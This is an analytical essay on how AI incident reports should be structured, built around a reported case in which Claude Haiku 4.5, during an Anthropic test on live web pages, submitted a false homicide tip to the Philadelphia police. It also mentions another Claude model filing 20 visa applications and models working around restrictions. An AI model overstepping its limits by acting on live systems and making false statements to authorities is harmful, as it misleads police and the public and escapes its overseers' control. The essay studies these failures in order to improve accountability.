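> *Illustration:* In July, Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen live web pages. Anthropic barred the model from logging in or buying anything, but not from submitting forms. On 18 July the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

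An engineer can now see possible fixes, such as giving the model a list of permitted actions instead of forbidden ones, or running the test on copies of web pages. A regulator could ask who reviewed the instructions and why nobody noticed the submission for 72 days. The police know which company to press for better safeguards, and a court has decisions to judge against a standard of reasonable care.

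This version changes the grammar and also adds facts. The added facts probably matter more, as they did in the experiments on road crashes. Anthropic disclosed the most important fact itself, but it began the sentence with "Claude was instructed" and didn't name who wrote the instructions.

The company version leaves out what the model wrote, so a reader can't see how odd the tip was. Shortening it to "Anthropic sent the police a false murder tip" would still name the responsible organisation, but it would mislead readers by suggesting that somebody there intended to do it. Pennsylvania's law on false reports covers people who pretend to have information about an offence when they know they have none. Nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip before September, so the short version would hint at a crime that the known facts don't support.

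### As a structured record

This illustration uses the published facts and leaves a space where only Anthropic can supply the answer.

| Entry | Illustrative record |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Anthropic, which also developed the model |
| What the model did | Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false statement about an unsolved homicide through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com |
| Which controls were missing | A rule against submitting forms, a barrier between the test and live websites, monitoring that caught the submission at the time |
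| Who decided on those controls | Anthropic (roles and reasons to be added by the company) |
| Who was affected | The Philadelphia police. The tip did not reach detectives. Any effect on the victim's family is unknown |
| Who found it | Anthropic |
| Date of event | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. |
| Date of detection | 28 September 2026, according to what Anthropic told the police |
| Date of notice | 7 October 2026 according to the police, 8 October according to Anthropic |
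| How sure the cause is | Gap in the instructions: confirmed by Anthropic. Why the model wrote a false statement: provisional |

The entry on who decided is the most important. Readers can miss this omission in a paragraph, but the gap is obvious in a table. The databases that name a developer and a deployer record less than this, because a company's name alone doesn't show which of its decisions mattered.

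Separate dates also make the police's complaint more precise. Faster notification could have saved at most nine of the 81 days, so the city would gain more by pressing Anthropic about monitoring. A regulator could also use the dates to compare detection times across companies. A nine-day notification time would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws, though the tip falls far below the reporting threshold in all three states.

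An engineer could search many such records for tests that ran on live websites. Hoefer argues that incident records can help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones and help insurers identify which controls reduce risk. Now that Anthropic has described this incident, a company whose agent later submits a false report to the police will find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

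The entry on missing controls is prone to hindsight, because after any incident somebody can think of a precaution that would have prevented it. To limit this, the writer could include only controls that the company had considered, already used elsewhere or added afterwards. The barrier to live websites qualifies because Anthropic later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour.

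The record also splits the incident into separate entries, so a reader has to work out that a random choice of page, a gap in the instructions and an open connection combined to produce the tip. A short narrative attached to the table would explain this better than more entries would.

### Categories or narrative

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends that standardised reports on security incidents involving AI agents avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. The paper draws on 23 experts to propose what such reports should contain. It mainly covers attacks on agents, but suggests that its way of describing an agent could also suit cases like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer.

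They have good reasons to worry about free text. It can contain personal data or trade secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident at a company so that the resulting report reveals confidential information. If an AI agent helps write the report, someone could also manipulate the agent into including information that should stay private. Fixed categories reduce these risks.

But a rare combination of categories can identify a company almost as easily as a name can. Suppose a database receives 400 reports a year, each with four fields and five options per field. There are 625 possible combinations for only 400 reports, so many of the reports would have a combination that no other report shares. If the publisher withheld every combination with fewer than ten reports, the unusual incidents would disappear first. With only two options per field, there would be 16 combinations, with an average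 of 25 reports in each. Most reports would then be safe to publish, but the Philadelphia tip might become "agent acted on an outside website, no serious harm". Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between detail and privacy.

Anthropic's four categories already leave out differences that matter for fixing the problem. The category for sensitive forms apparently covers both the Philadelphia incident and the 20 visa applications that another Claude model submitted to the State Department. Anthropic had meant the model in the visa case to use a practice form, but it hadn't told the model in Philadelphia to avoid forms. An engineer would fix the visa problem by making the model respect a limit, and the Philadelphia problem partly by setting one.

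Reporters can also be forced to choose a category when the facts don't settle which one applies. The federal definition of a control incident depends on whether an agent took "uninstructed" actions. Anthropic had told Claude to perform tasks on web pages and hadn't forbidden using forms, so a compliance officer could defend either answer. Quoting the instructions in one sentence would tell readers more than ticking a box.

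Pustozerova and colleagues write that people involved in an incident may describe different "realities". The police emphasised that the tip looked as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide, while Anthropic emphasised that the model seemed to be producing example content. A narrative can include both accounts. Free text has also revealed what categories missed, such as deaths that device makers had filed under other headings.

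Their proposed fields would help an engineer reconstruct the Philadelphia run. They cover the tools an agent could use and the ones it used, its intended and actual autonomy, and the chain of people or agents that passed it the task. But no field records who approved the controls, and a company could complete every field without explaining why its instructions allowed the model to submit forms.

The proposal works better as a rule for publication than for the whole report. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the evidence a company logs and what it discloses, and suggest that the level of detail could depend on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. A regulator could therefore receive the full narrative while the public database shows categories. Editing can often protect people without removing the narrative. Anthropic published the wording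 of the tip but replaced the street name with a description in brackets, which makes the victim harder to identify without removing anything an engineer needs.

### Is naming a decision a legal admission?

A company's lawyers would probably dislike the entry on who made the decision, because a candid report can help a plaintiff or, as Hoefer adds, a regulator or prosecutor. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, even if those statements never include the word "fault".

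However, a company can state a decision without admitting negligence. A plaintiff would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm. The Philadelphia incident caused little harm to sue over. In a more serious case, the plaintiff's lawyers could demand the instructions themselves, so a vague report would mostly delay them. The company can reduce its risk by writing "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" instead of "we carelessly forgot to". A no-admission clause would reduce the risk a little further.

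American federal courts also generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence. A company can therefore record that it cut off live internet access with less risk than it might expect, although many courts don't extend that protection to the investigation behind a repair. The objection is still strong for serious incidents, where the company has the most to lose, and these are also the incidents the public could learn the most from. An official form that requires the entry would help in those cases, because leaving it blank would break a rule.

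### Are early causes too unreliable to record?

Early explanations are sometimes wrong, as Anthropic's was for the incidents it disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anyone who read only that story would have missed the later finding that the model's reasoning was biased.

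That is a good reason to record decisions separately from causes. The instructions for the Philadelphia test are written down, so further analysis won't change what they permitted. Anthropic's view of why the model wrote the tip could change, since the company wrote that its view of these cases "may change with further analysis". Its broader explanation, that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", seems a poor fit here. Anthropic uses the term for a model that works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, but no published account describes anything blocking the model in this test.

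Each cause in a record should have a date and a note on how to test it. For example, Anthropic could repeat the Philadelphia task with a rule against submitting forms. If the model still submitted them, the missing rule would be a weaker explanation. Companies can also let outsiders check their work. In September, Anthropic released the transcript of one of the incidents it had disclosed in July, so that others could build on its analysis. When a company changes its explanation, it should keep the earlier one visible, because readers and journalists may have already acted on it.

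### Will staff stop reporting?

If a report answered "who decided" by naming the engineer who wrote the instructions, colleagues might well hide their own mistakes. The public doesn't need the name, because a role is enough to show whether one engineer could approve a test on live websites or a manager had to review it. Aviation makes a similar distinction when it identifies the airline but protects the pilot.

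In a small team, though, a role can identify someone as surely as a name. The published record could then mention only "Anthropic", while a confidential version for a regulator or outside investigator includes the role. The engineer would still need protection from retaliation inside the company. Senior executives who approve a risky test have a weaker claim to anonymity, because answering for such decisions is part of their job.

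People may also stop writing decisions down. If investigators use the approval log to find someone to blame, managers may approve tests in conversation instead, much as GM's staff learned to avoid certain words. The form could discourage this by treating "nobody recorded who approved this" as a finding about the company, and by asking for the reason behind each decision as well as the role of the person who made it. An engineer who explains that she barred purchases and logins because they seemed the most likely ways to cause harm looks more careful than one who gives no reasons.
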